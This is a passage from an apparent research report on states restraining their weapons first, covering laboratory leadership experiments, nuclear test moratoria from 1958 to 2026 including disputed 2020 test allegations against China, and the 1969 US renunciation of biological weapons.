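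When followers also knew the amount, a visible first move brought no overall gain. The players faced a prisoner's dilemma whenever the shared option was worth 30 pence. If both contributed, each earned 60 pence, but a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 70 and left the leader with 30. A third of followers still matched a leader who had contributed, and none contributed after a leader who had not. Contributing costs the leader 10 pence and brings in 30 if the follower matches, so a leader with a one-third chance of being matched breaks even. Only 27 per cent of leaders contributed in this situation, so followers contributed in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent when they could not see the leader's choice.

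These results fit Brandt's argument that a government which privately knows its costs are low can persuade others by acting on that knowledge. They also suggest that setting an example has much less effect when everyone already understands the costs and benefits. In the Nottingham game, though, the leader could not profit by getting a follower to make a worthless contribution. A state that has finished its own weapons tests may gain by persuading a rival that testing is unnecessary, so the rival has more reason to distrust its example.

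### What the power to exclude adds

In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (2007), Güth, Levati and colleagues found that leaders raised contributions even without authority over the others. The effect was larger when leaders could, after each round, exclude one follower from the next. The excluded follower kept the 25 tokens but received nothing from the pot. Rivas and Sutter compared some of these results with their own new treatments, using the public-goods game described above.

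| Type of group | Number of groups | Average contribution out of 25, rounds 1–16 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 14 | 10.0 |
| Appointed leader who can exclude | 14 | 20.8 |
| Appointed leader who can reward | 19 | 14.2 |
| Any member may volunteer to go first | 17 | 15.7 |
| Same order of leaders, but imposed | 14 | 8.7 |
| Appointed leader who goes last | 18 | 10.9 |

Groups whose leader could exclude members contributed about twice as much as groups without a leader, and their contributions stayed high over the 16 rounds instead of declining. Leaders who could pay a bonus to one follower did not get significantly larger contributions than the leaders without power in Güth and colleagues' study. The leader's example therefore seems to explain part of the higher contributions in the groups with exclusion, and the threat of exclusion most of them.

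Exclusion also made leading profitable. Leaders gave about 1.8 tokens more per round than their followers, and so earned that much less than they did. But these averages imply that if nobody is excluded, a leader earns about 36 tokens a round, compared with 31 for a player in a group without a leader.

The threat of exclusion resembles a trade ban on states outside a treaty, but it was unusually easy to use in the laboratory. The leader saw every contribution and could identify whoever gave least, whereas a government that suspects a rival of running a secret weapons programme may not know whether there is anything to punish. Players also started each round with equal resources. Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2005) gave players unequal amounts and found that a leader still helped, but less, and that the power to exclude no longer made a significant difference. When players did not know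 how unequal they were, leadership had almost no effect. States are very unequal and often conceal what they have, so the doubling in the table is probably close to the best case.

Leaders who volunteered were much more effective than those who were appointed. Rivas and Sutter recorded who had gone first in each round of the volunteer groups, then imposed the same order on new groups. Average contributions were 15.7 in the volunteer groups but 8.7 in the new ones, which is lower than in groups with no leader. People who choose to go first may be more generous, and followers may also give them more credit for going first. Either explanation would make appointed leaders a poor guide to states, which normally decide for themselves whether to go first.

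Even so, example alone does not always work. Van der Heijden and Moxnes cite a public-goods experiment by Simon Gächter and Elke Renner that found no significant difference between groups with and without a leader. Güth and colleagues found that groups with a leader did much better, but only a minority of groups managed to install one when given the choice.

### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of Osgood's GRIT strategy in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Their subjects played against a simulated opponent whose behavior the experimenters controlled.

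Lindskold and Finch (1981) had 48 people play 30 rounds of a game against an opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After round ten, some subjects received a note promising cooperation if they cooperated too. Others received a note in the spirit of GRIT, which promised cooperation without conditions and explained that this was how both players could earn the most. A third group received no note. The unconditional promise drew more cooperation than the conditional one, especially in the last ten rounds. The opponent played the same way in those rounds whichever note it had sent, so the difference came from how it had announced its intentions.

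Firmness before conciliation seems to help too. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) reports an experiment in which 60 women could threaten and impose a ten-point penalty on an opponent who did not cooperate. The opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points and later began to send honest promises of cooperation. Women who had faced equal retaliation of 10 points responded more cooperatively to the first promises than those who had faced 5 or 20. This fits Osgood's view that conciliation should not look like weakness, although the penalties were only small losses of points.

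These experiments show how people respond to a conciliatory opponent, but they do not test whether conciliation is safe for that opponent. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), as in the 1981 study, the simulated player ended with ten rounds of unbroken cooperation, even if the subject was exploiting it. It lost points in a round when it was exploited, but it was just as able to respond in the next. In an arms race, a rival that keeps working during the leader's pause may get so far ahead that the leader cannot catch up. None of the games described here allows such a lasting advantage, so they probably make going first look safer than it is for a state with a capable military rival.

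### Whether citizens demand reciprocity

A government that restrains itself first also needs support at home, and voters might object to sacrifices that other countries avoid. Researchers have studied this mostly through surveys about climate policy. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for cutting fossil-fuel use only if other countries did the same. More people supported pressuring polluting countries through economic sanctions or public shaming, particularly if those countries were breaking a treaty.

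*Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy* (Bernauer, Dong and colleagues, 2016) found strong public support in China for climate measures that did not depend on what other countries did. It argues that the Chinese government could draw on this support to overcome domestic obstacles to cutting emissions. But Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so their opinions constrain it less directly than voters' opinions do in a democracy.

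In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) used three experiments across ten major carbon-emitting countries to test whether one government's pledge raised support for ambitious climate policy in other countries. Only unconditional pledges did, even though a conditional pledge shows foreign voters what their own country's action would bring in return. Countries that wanted money or technology from abroad gained foreign support for those transfers only if they combined their conditional pledges with ambitious unconditional ones.

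The advantage of unconditional promises appears both in Lindskold and Finch's game and in surveys of the public. But survey respondents pay nothing for supporting a costly policy, and they may be less generous when their own fuel bills rise. Climate policy is also a relatively easy test of such promises, because a country that cuts its emissions first does not become easier to attack. Voters may well be less willing to accept limits on their own country's weapons that other countries don't match.

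## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 2026

Nuclear testing offers the longest record of states accepting limits on their weapons, abandoning those limits and trying again. Governments explode nuclear devices to prove new designs, make warheads smaller and check that old ones still work. A state that stops testing keeps the weapons it has, but a rival that continues may build better ones.

Four times since 1958, a leading nuclear power has stopped some or all of its tests before its main rival was bound to do the same.

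| First mover | Announced | First match by the main rival | Response gap | Treaty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, all tests | 31 March 1958 | United States stops, 31 October 1958 | 7 months | 5½ years, and then not for underground tests |
| United States, atmospheric tests only | 10 June 1963 | Soviet Union signs a treaty, 5 August 1963 | 8 weeks | 4 months |
| Soviet Union, all tests | 29 July 1985 | None before the halt ended in February 1987 | Never closed | No treaty |
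| Soviet Union, all tests | 5 October 1991 | US law halts tests, 2 October 1992 | 12 months | Open after 35 years |

### The halt of 1958 and the Soviet return to testing

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a test series, and reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. Both were about to begin their own series. The United States carried out about 75 tests over the next seven months.

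President Dwight Eisenhower was under pressure to stop nuclear testing. Fallout had alarmed the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect violations of a test ban. Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, the day treaty talks were to open, and Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union considered itself released from its earlier halt by the Western tests and resumed testing on 30 September. Its last two explosions came in the first days of November, after the Western halt had begun. Eisenhower did not resume testing in response, and none of the three powers tested again for almost three years.

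The seven-month response gap therefore makes the Soviet example look more influential than it was, because the Soviet moratorium had lapsed before any other state matched it. Moscow's announcement added to the pressure on Eisenhower, but so did radioactive fallout and the scientists' report. By October, the United States had also finished the tests it had planned for that year.

The 1958 moratorium covered only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Because France was an American ally, Soviet negotiators could argue that the West was still testing through a partner, and they warned that further French tests might lead the Soviet Union to resume its own. The commitments were also weakening. Khrushchev had promised in August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western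 powers did, but Eisenhower declared at the end of that year that the United States was free to test again and would only give notice first.

On 10 July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first device two days later. It carried out more than fifty further tests by early November, including one of a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful ever exploded.

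Soviet designers had kept working throughout the halt, so they had new devices ready to test. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks, but it did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. That delay is a rough measure of the advantage the Soviet Union gained by resuming first. This advantage was not decisive, because the United States carried out 96 tests in 1962 to the Soviet Union's 79. President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that another Soviet series with no American reply could be much more dangerous. He said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

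### A ban for the atmosphere only

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge did not require inspectors because aircraft can collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion far outside the country responsible. Underground explosions are much harder to identify from a distance because they can be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on a ban covering underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

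On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests. Negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 10 October. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The pledge probably contributed to this quick success by helping Khrushchev believe that Kennedy meant what he said, but both men already had strong reasons to settle. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in the atmosphere the previous December without any pledge from Kennedy. It had rejected a very similar American and British draft treaty in August 1962, when it was in the middle of a test series. By the following summer it had finished that series, quarrelled openly with China and come through the Cuban missile crisis, and it was more willing to agree to a treaty.

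Kennedy also prepared for another sudden Soviet return to testing like the one in 1961. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he promised a vigorous underground testing programme, well-funded laboratories, better monitoring and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests. The ban did far more for public health than for arms control, as underground testing then expanded and roughly 700 of the 1,030 American tests came after the treaty.

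France and China refused to sign, and China denounced the treaty as a fraud that would let the existing nuclear powers keep their monopoly. Both eventually followed it in practice.

- France held its last atmospheric test in September 1974, eleven years after the treaty. Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice over fallout in the Pacific, and French officials announced during the case that future tests would be underground. The court ruled that these public statements bound France legally, although no other state had given anything in return.
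- China's last atmospheric test, in October 1980, was also the last by any country. It did not formally promise to stop until 1986.

Each country had learned to test underground, so it gave up much less by ending atmospheric tests than it would have in 1963. Complaints from neighbours partly explain the French decision. The superpowers' example had been there all along, but it had not been enough by itself.

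### Gorbachev's nineteen months

Gorbachev was the next leader to stop testing first, and the United States did not match his halt. He had proposed a joint halt in a letter to Reagan on 10 June 1985, seven weeks before he announced his own. He renewed the Soviet halt in January 1986 as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, in May after the Chernobyl accident, in August, and in January 1987.

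Bidgood and Revill describe two further reasons for Washington's refusal, besides the memory of 1961, the suspicion that Moscow had already finished its tests, and the lack of verification. The United States had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981, while a similar Soviet effort was winding down, so a joint halt would have interrupted the American programme. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hinder the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's project for shooting down missiles. They were at least partly right, since a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit lists ways test limits could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

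A more tactful approach by Gorbachev would not have changed the American answer. His letter reached Reagan only a day before the public broadcast, which convinced American officials that it was a "grandstand call". They hurried out their own invitation to the Nevada test site before Gorbachev could speak, and the Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction. But in December 1985 Reagan signed a directive concluding that the United States would "have to conduct nuclear tests" for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. An administration with this view has no reason to stop testing even if it trusts its rival completely. In the terms used earlier, Gorbachev was offering reassurance to a government whose payoffs, at least on testing, were those of a prisoner's dilemma.

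He had also been too hopeful, which fits Brandt's warning about optimistic leaders. He first gave Washington five months to reply, but the United States took more than seven years to stop testing.

The Soviet Union risked letting American designers pull ahead while its own were idle. It limited that risk by keeping its test site ready, and it exploded a device on 26 February 1987, three weeks after the first American test of that year.

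The halt affected monitoring more than testing. In July 1986 it allowed the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American and Soviet officials met six times in Geneva between that month and July 1987 to discuss verification. Much of the argument concerned a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid disputes over whether the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit.

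Geology had caused part of that dispute. The hard rock under the Kazakh site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula calibrated in Nevada made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In August and September 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's site, which gave seismologists the data to correct the error. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

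Historians mostly agree about the halt's effect on mistrust, though it is hard to isolate. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Soviet persistence "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that the halt improved the Soviet image among the American public and US allies, but only among a few members of Reagan's administration. This partly supports Osgood's advice to keep going without a reply. However, Gorbachev was making many other concessions at the time, and his later agreement to scrap intermediate-range missiles under inspection must have done more to change minds in Washington.

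### How the last five testers stopped

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It had already lost the use of its main test site, in Kazakhstan, where the poet Olzhas Suleimenov had founded a protest movement in 1989 after radioactive gas leaked from underground tests. Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991. In October 1991, Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to testing as part of his response to American cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, but by then his government could barely test any more. Russia renewed the halt after the Soviet collapse.

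France was the first to follow, when President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992 and urged the other nuclear powers to join him. In Washington, a group of senators led by Mark Hatfield attached a test moratorium to a spending bill, arguing that Russia and France had already stopped testing. The bill also funded a particle accelerator in Texas that President Bush wanted. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992 but called the test provision "highly objectionable".

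The law worked in stages:

1. It stopped all American tests for nine months.
2. After that it allowed up to fifteen, chiefly to improve the safety of existing warheads.
3. It banned tests altogether after September 1996, unless another country tested after that date.

President Bill Clinton conducted none of the fifteen permitted tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt for as long as no other nation tested. Britain had to stop as well because Nevada was its only test site. China tested a nuclear device that October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible resumption of US testing but then extended the halt again.

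The others kept to their moratoria while China, and soon France, tested openly. President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would hold a final series in the Pacific, to certify a new warhead and collect data for computer simulation. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, amid boycotts and riots in Tahiti, and then dismantled the site. China held seven tests between the American law and its own halt, the last on 29 July 1996. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that these plans for "final tests" strained the treaty talks, but neither the United States nor Russia resumed testing. In 1961, one country's return to testing had ended the halt within two weeks. By 1995 Washington and Moscow no longer saw each other as urgent threats, and they could see that the French and Chinese programmes were small and near their end.

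A deadline did much to bring China and France in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have forsworn nuclear weapons, was due to expire in 1995 unless its members extended it. The states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely as part of a package that included a complete test ban by 1996 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The nuclear powers badly wanted that extension. The approaching test ban gave China a reason to stop testing, but it also made China hurry to finish work on smaller warheads while it could still test. China's response gap, counted from Gorbachev's announcement, was almost five years.

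India blocked the final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the negotiating conference in August 1996. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later.

### A treaty that nine states keep out of force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will take effect 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. The listed states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so they might be able to build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia insisted that the list include India, because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India replied that it would never sign a treaty that pressed it to give up testing while others kept their arsenals.

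The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The missing states are the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea, along with Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified. Other states continue to join, but their ratifications do not bring entry into force any closer. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) records that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July.

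The holdouts are largely waiting for one another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48, and many analysts expect China to ratify only after the United States does. India looks to China, Pakistan to India, and Egypt and Iran to Israel. This looks like an assurance game in which the states have settled on the worse outcome by staying out of the treaty, although most of them have reached the better outcome in practice by not testing.

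The signatories among them also have some legal duty not to test. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that a nuclear test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). By that statement, the United States, Russia and China may not test even though the treaty is not in force.

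#### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Only three countries have openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature. The Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force counts ten occasions in all (CTBTO, 2026). India tested on two days in May 1998 and Pakistan on two days later that month. The United States and others imposed sanctions, and both governments declared moratoria within weeks.

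Keeping its moratorium later helped India gain access to foreign reactors and nuclear fuel. In 2008, after India reaffirmed the moratorium, the countries that export nuclear technology lifted their ban on such sales. A new Indian test would put that trade at risk. Pakistan has received no similar deal and has mainly tied its restraint to India's.

The Indian tests also met the condition in a 1992 American law that allowed the United States to resume testing if another country tested after September 1996. The United States did not resume testing in 1998, because an Indian bomb hardly affected its balance with Russia or China. The American moratorium has rested on presidential policy since the Indian tests.

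North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017, despite the example of the established powers and the Security Council's sanctions. It announced a moratorium in 2018, shortly before talks with Trump. Kim Jong Un said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound by it, but North Korea has not tested since 2017.

#### Russia withdraws its ratification

In 2000 Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States had signed but not ratified. Russia's parliament withdrew the ratification in October 2023. Russian officials presented this as a response to the United States' long failure to ratify and said Russia would test only if the United States did. Russia remains a signatory, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that it has kept the national laws that implement the treaty.

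Russia had ratified the treaty first, but the United States did not follow. Russia lost little by withdrawing its ratification because the treaty was not in force, but the withdrawal made the halt in testing more fragile. Each side now says it will refrain from testing only as long as the other does.

### Trump's order and the accusations of secret tests

On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He made a complaint common among leading states that believe others are exploiting their restraint, telling a television interviewer, "They test and we don't test" (quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*).

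His officials read the order narrowly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the test site, said he expected "noncritical explosions", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025). These use conventional explosives to check the parts of a weapon without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the treaty permits them. Sources told CNN that no plans for explosive tests were under way. In May 2026 Wright still said such tests were unnecessary, though he acknowledged that the president could decide otherwise (Salem, *Wright*, 2026).

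In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The administration also repeated an older accusation that Russia had carried out very small nuclear explosions. Both governments deny testing, and China's foreign ministry called the charge a pretext for American tests.

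#### What the instruments recorded

The public evidence is a faint seismic signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, put the event at magnitude 2.75 and located it at Lop Nur, China's old test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. North Korea's first test, of less than a kiloton, registered about 4.1. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold difference in ground motion, so the 2020 event shook the ground roughly one-twentieth as much.

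Independent analysts could not settle the matter. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that its network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, too weak to identify. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The waves were consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake could produce the same pattern, especially with only one good station to go by. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies found nothing conclusive in satellite images, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026).

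According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna has cited Floyd in China's defence, saying that the network detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. That goes further than Floyd's later and fuller statement that the data did not allow a confident answer either way.

#### How a state might hide a test

DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. American scientists proposed the idea in 1959, during the first moratorium, and it contributed to the failure of talks on a complete test ban.

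Liang gives the best estimates of how well an underground cavity muffles an explosion, from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences. The greatest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock such as that at Lop Nur, the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

The chance of detecting a test depends on its location. Floyd says the network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. Near known test sites, seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests, which may let them detect explosions of a few tons or less. A decoupled test at Lop Nur could therefore be detected without experts agreeing on what it was. A state that moved to an unfamiliar site might in principle hide a much larger explosion. But the cavity used for decoupling has to grow in proportion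 to the yield, and the testers could not be sure beforehand how much of the shock it would absorb.

Small tests are also worth less. The National Academies report, as Liang summarises it, gives a rough scale of their military value.

| Yield | What a state could learn |
|---|---|
| Barely above a self-sustaining reaction | Whether a weapon is safe in an accident, answers to some design questions, and whether some simple fission designs work |
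| Up to 100 tons | How to develop low-yield fission weapons without fusion boosting |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Whether improved or more compact designs work |

If the US allegation that China conducted a nuclear test in 2020 is true, China probably learned something useful but could not have confirmed that a new hydrogen bomb works at full yield. The alleged preparations for tests of several hundred tons matter more, because such tests would fall in the highest yield band.

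The monitoring network is far better than the one the Geneva scientists imagined in 1958. When complete, it will have 337 facilities that monitor tremors in the ground, sounds in the ocean, low-frequency waves in the air and radioactive particles. More than 90 per cent of them are running, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. But the treaty doesn't allow on-site inspections until it enters into force. By refusing to ratify it, the United States has given up the best way to test its own accusation, and China has given up the chance to use the same inspections to clear its name.

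### The position in late 2026

No state had openly resumed explosive testing by October 2026. In his 9 October speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that no country was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations.

The United States has moved away from the treaty without leaving it. In 2025 it cast the only vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the ban, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026), Russia blames the United States for the treaty's failure, and the voluntary moratorium is now also in question.

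On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off a large conventional explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear ones (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that it imitated the kind of test China is accused of hiding. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, reported that the US administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. Similar exchanges with the Soviet Union settled the argument over the 150-kiloton limit in the 1980s, but they took place only after relations had improved. Visits now could not establish what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

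### Did the leaders give up little?

Critics of the test ban outside the nuclear club, especially India, have long argued that the great powers stopped testing because they had exploded so many devices that they could rely on their records and on computers instead. The number of tests those powers conducted gives this argument some support.

| Country | Acknowledged tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
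| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |

(India and Pakistan each set off several devices at almost the same moment, which this count treats as one test.)

The United States and the Soviet Union, which had tested the most, were the first to stop for good, apart from Britain, which depended on the American test site. France resumed testing for one last series to gather data for its simulations, then closed its test site. China, which had far less test data than the superpowers, was the last of the five to stop. One would expect this order if governments stopped testing once they had learned enough.

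In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) saw "no technical reasons" for the United States to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada argued at a later hearing that China and Russia "have more to gain from testing than we do". The nominee, Brandon Williams, agreed that today's confidence in the stockpile is based on data from Cold War tests.

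But when Congress imposed the halt, nobody knew whether simulation would be good enough. Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced testing with computing and laboratory experiments, dates from 1993, after the last American test. The Bush administration believed it needed more tests for safety and reliability. Clinton then gave up fifteen tests that the law allowed. Seven years after the last test, doubts about simulation still helped to defeat the treaty in the Senate. The halt also imposed a lasting limit, because the United States can't prove a radically new warhead without an explosion. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts fear new designs now under development will lead to demands for tests.

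The order in which states stopped testing also counts against the critics' view. The Soviet Union stopped first on three of the four occasions, and each time it had tested less than the United States, with only about half as many tests by March 1958. It had usually finished a series or, by 1991, lost its main test site. A pause in a country's own programme is a better predictor of who stops first than its total number of tests.

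India itself is the clearest exception. It stopped after two days of tests, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to run them, said the hydrogen bomb's yield had been far below the official figure. The government rejected this. If he was right, India has had a strong technical reason to test again, but it has not done so. Sanctions, and later access to nuclear trade, evidently mattered more.

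The claim is nearly right about 1963, when the superpowers moved their tests underground, and about the choice the United States faces today. It is less accurate about 1992, when the United States took a real technical gamble that later succeeded. That success has since weakened the American example. If Chinese planners think the United States has little use for further tests, they learn almost nothing about its intentions from its continued restraint, while they have more to gain from another test because China has done far fewer.

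## The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, although it had to take its rivals' restraint largely on trust. Seismometers and aircraft can detect a nuclear test from outside the country that carries it out, but there is no comparable way to detect bacteria growing in a laboratory. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly building what FAS calls by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

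### What Nixon gave up, and why

On 25 November 1969 Nixon said the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". Research would continue only for defence, such as work on immunisation, and the Pentagon was to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. He also endorsed a British draft treaty against the weapons. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce.

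The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Tests on land and at sea had convinced the army that it could mount a large-scale attack, though Bidgood and Revill note that it held only a limited inventory of agents and means of delivery. The President's Science Advisory Committee, however, found that germs act slowly, work unreliably in the field, have unpredictable effects and deteriorate in storage. It recommended ending production and keeping only defensive research. The National Security Council, which could count on nuclear weapons for retaliation, reached a similar view. Biological weapons seem to have been the easier decision, since, according to the summary in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the council's meeting of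 18 November dealt mainly with chemical weapons, whose deterrent value it wanted to keep.

Officials also worried that the weapons would spread. A 1964 CIA report had warned that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological weapons. A cheap means of mass killing is more useful to a poor state than to one with thousands of nuclear warheads, so the United States stood to gain from a universal ban.

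Protest affected the timing of the renunciation. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which the Soviet Union denounced as a crime against humanity. Some 5,000 scientists petitioned for a policy review and an end to herbicide use. At the United Nations, non-aligned states were pressing for the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas and germs in war, to be interpreted as covering both tear gas and herbicides. Renouncing biological weapons let Nixon answer some of this criticism without giving up the chemicals used in Vietnam. He wanted to look like a peacemaker, but he was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed and left the renunciation out of his memoirs.

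### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain had suggested in July 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons first, since chemical weapons would be harder to ban, and it presented a draft treaty the next year. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both. The United States told the British ambassador about Nixon's decision the day before he announced it, but apparently gave the Soviet Union no warning.

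In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that the Soviet position was changing. By the end of March 1971 Moscow had submitted its own draft, which covered only biological weapons and toxins, and on 5 August the two superpowers submitted identical texts that they had negotiated mostly between themselves. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the superpowers removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Both governments seem to have cared more about the nuclear arms talks then under way, and they treated the convention partly as a step towards agreement in those talks.

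Nixon's announcement probably made the Soviet shift easier, because the United States was now offering to ban weapons it had already given up. Moscow also had other reasons. It had fought border clashes with China in 1969, the arms race was straining its economy, and it wanted better relations with Washington.

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. The US Senate did not approve it during Nixon's first term, and it entered into force only in March 1975, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all ratified it. France refused to sign because the treaty had no means of verification, although French law banned the weapons in 1972. France acceded in September 1984 and China that November, neither having won any change to the text by waiting. China also complained about the lack of verification when it joined.

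| Gap, counted from 25 November 1969 | By legal commitment | By conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Response gap | 2 years 4 months, to the Soviet signature | At least 22 years, to Russia's promise in 1992 to stop |
| Treaty gap | 5 years 4 months | Does not apply |
| Holdout gap | 15 years, to China's accession | Uncertain, since Russia's military laboratories remain closed |

The 15-year holdout gap is based on counting France and China as the last essential states to join. Israel had still not signed by 2025, so counting it as essential would make the gap at least 55 years.

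### Destroying the weapons in public

The United States tried to make its restraint visible, though no treaty required it to. From July 1971 it destroyed its agents and munitions and began converting the facilities while American and foreign reporters watched. It also published more about its past research. Bidgood and Revill call this sort of display demonstrative verification, in which a state that has disarmed provides its own proof.

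In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to see former weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes a report in *Science* that the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it, because the conversion had hardly begun. Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit.

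Better timing might have made the tour more impressive, but the main difficulty was that public destruction can't rule out that weapons work has moved elsewhere. It can only show that particular stocks and buildings no longer serve a weapons programme. Soviet officials suspected that American universities and companies had taken over the work. The director of a Soviet institute for American studies later told Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered.

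### Biopreparat

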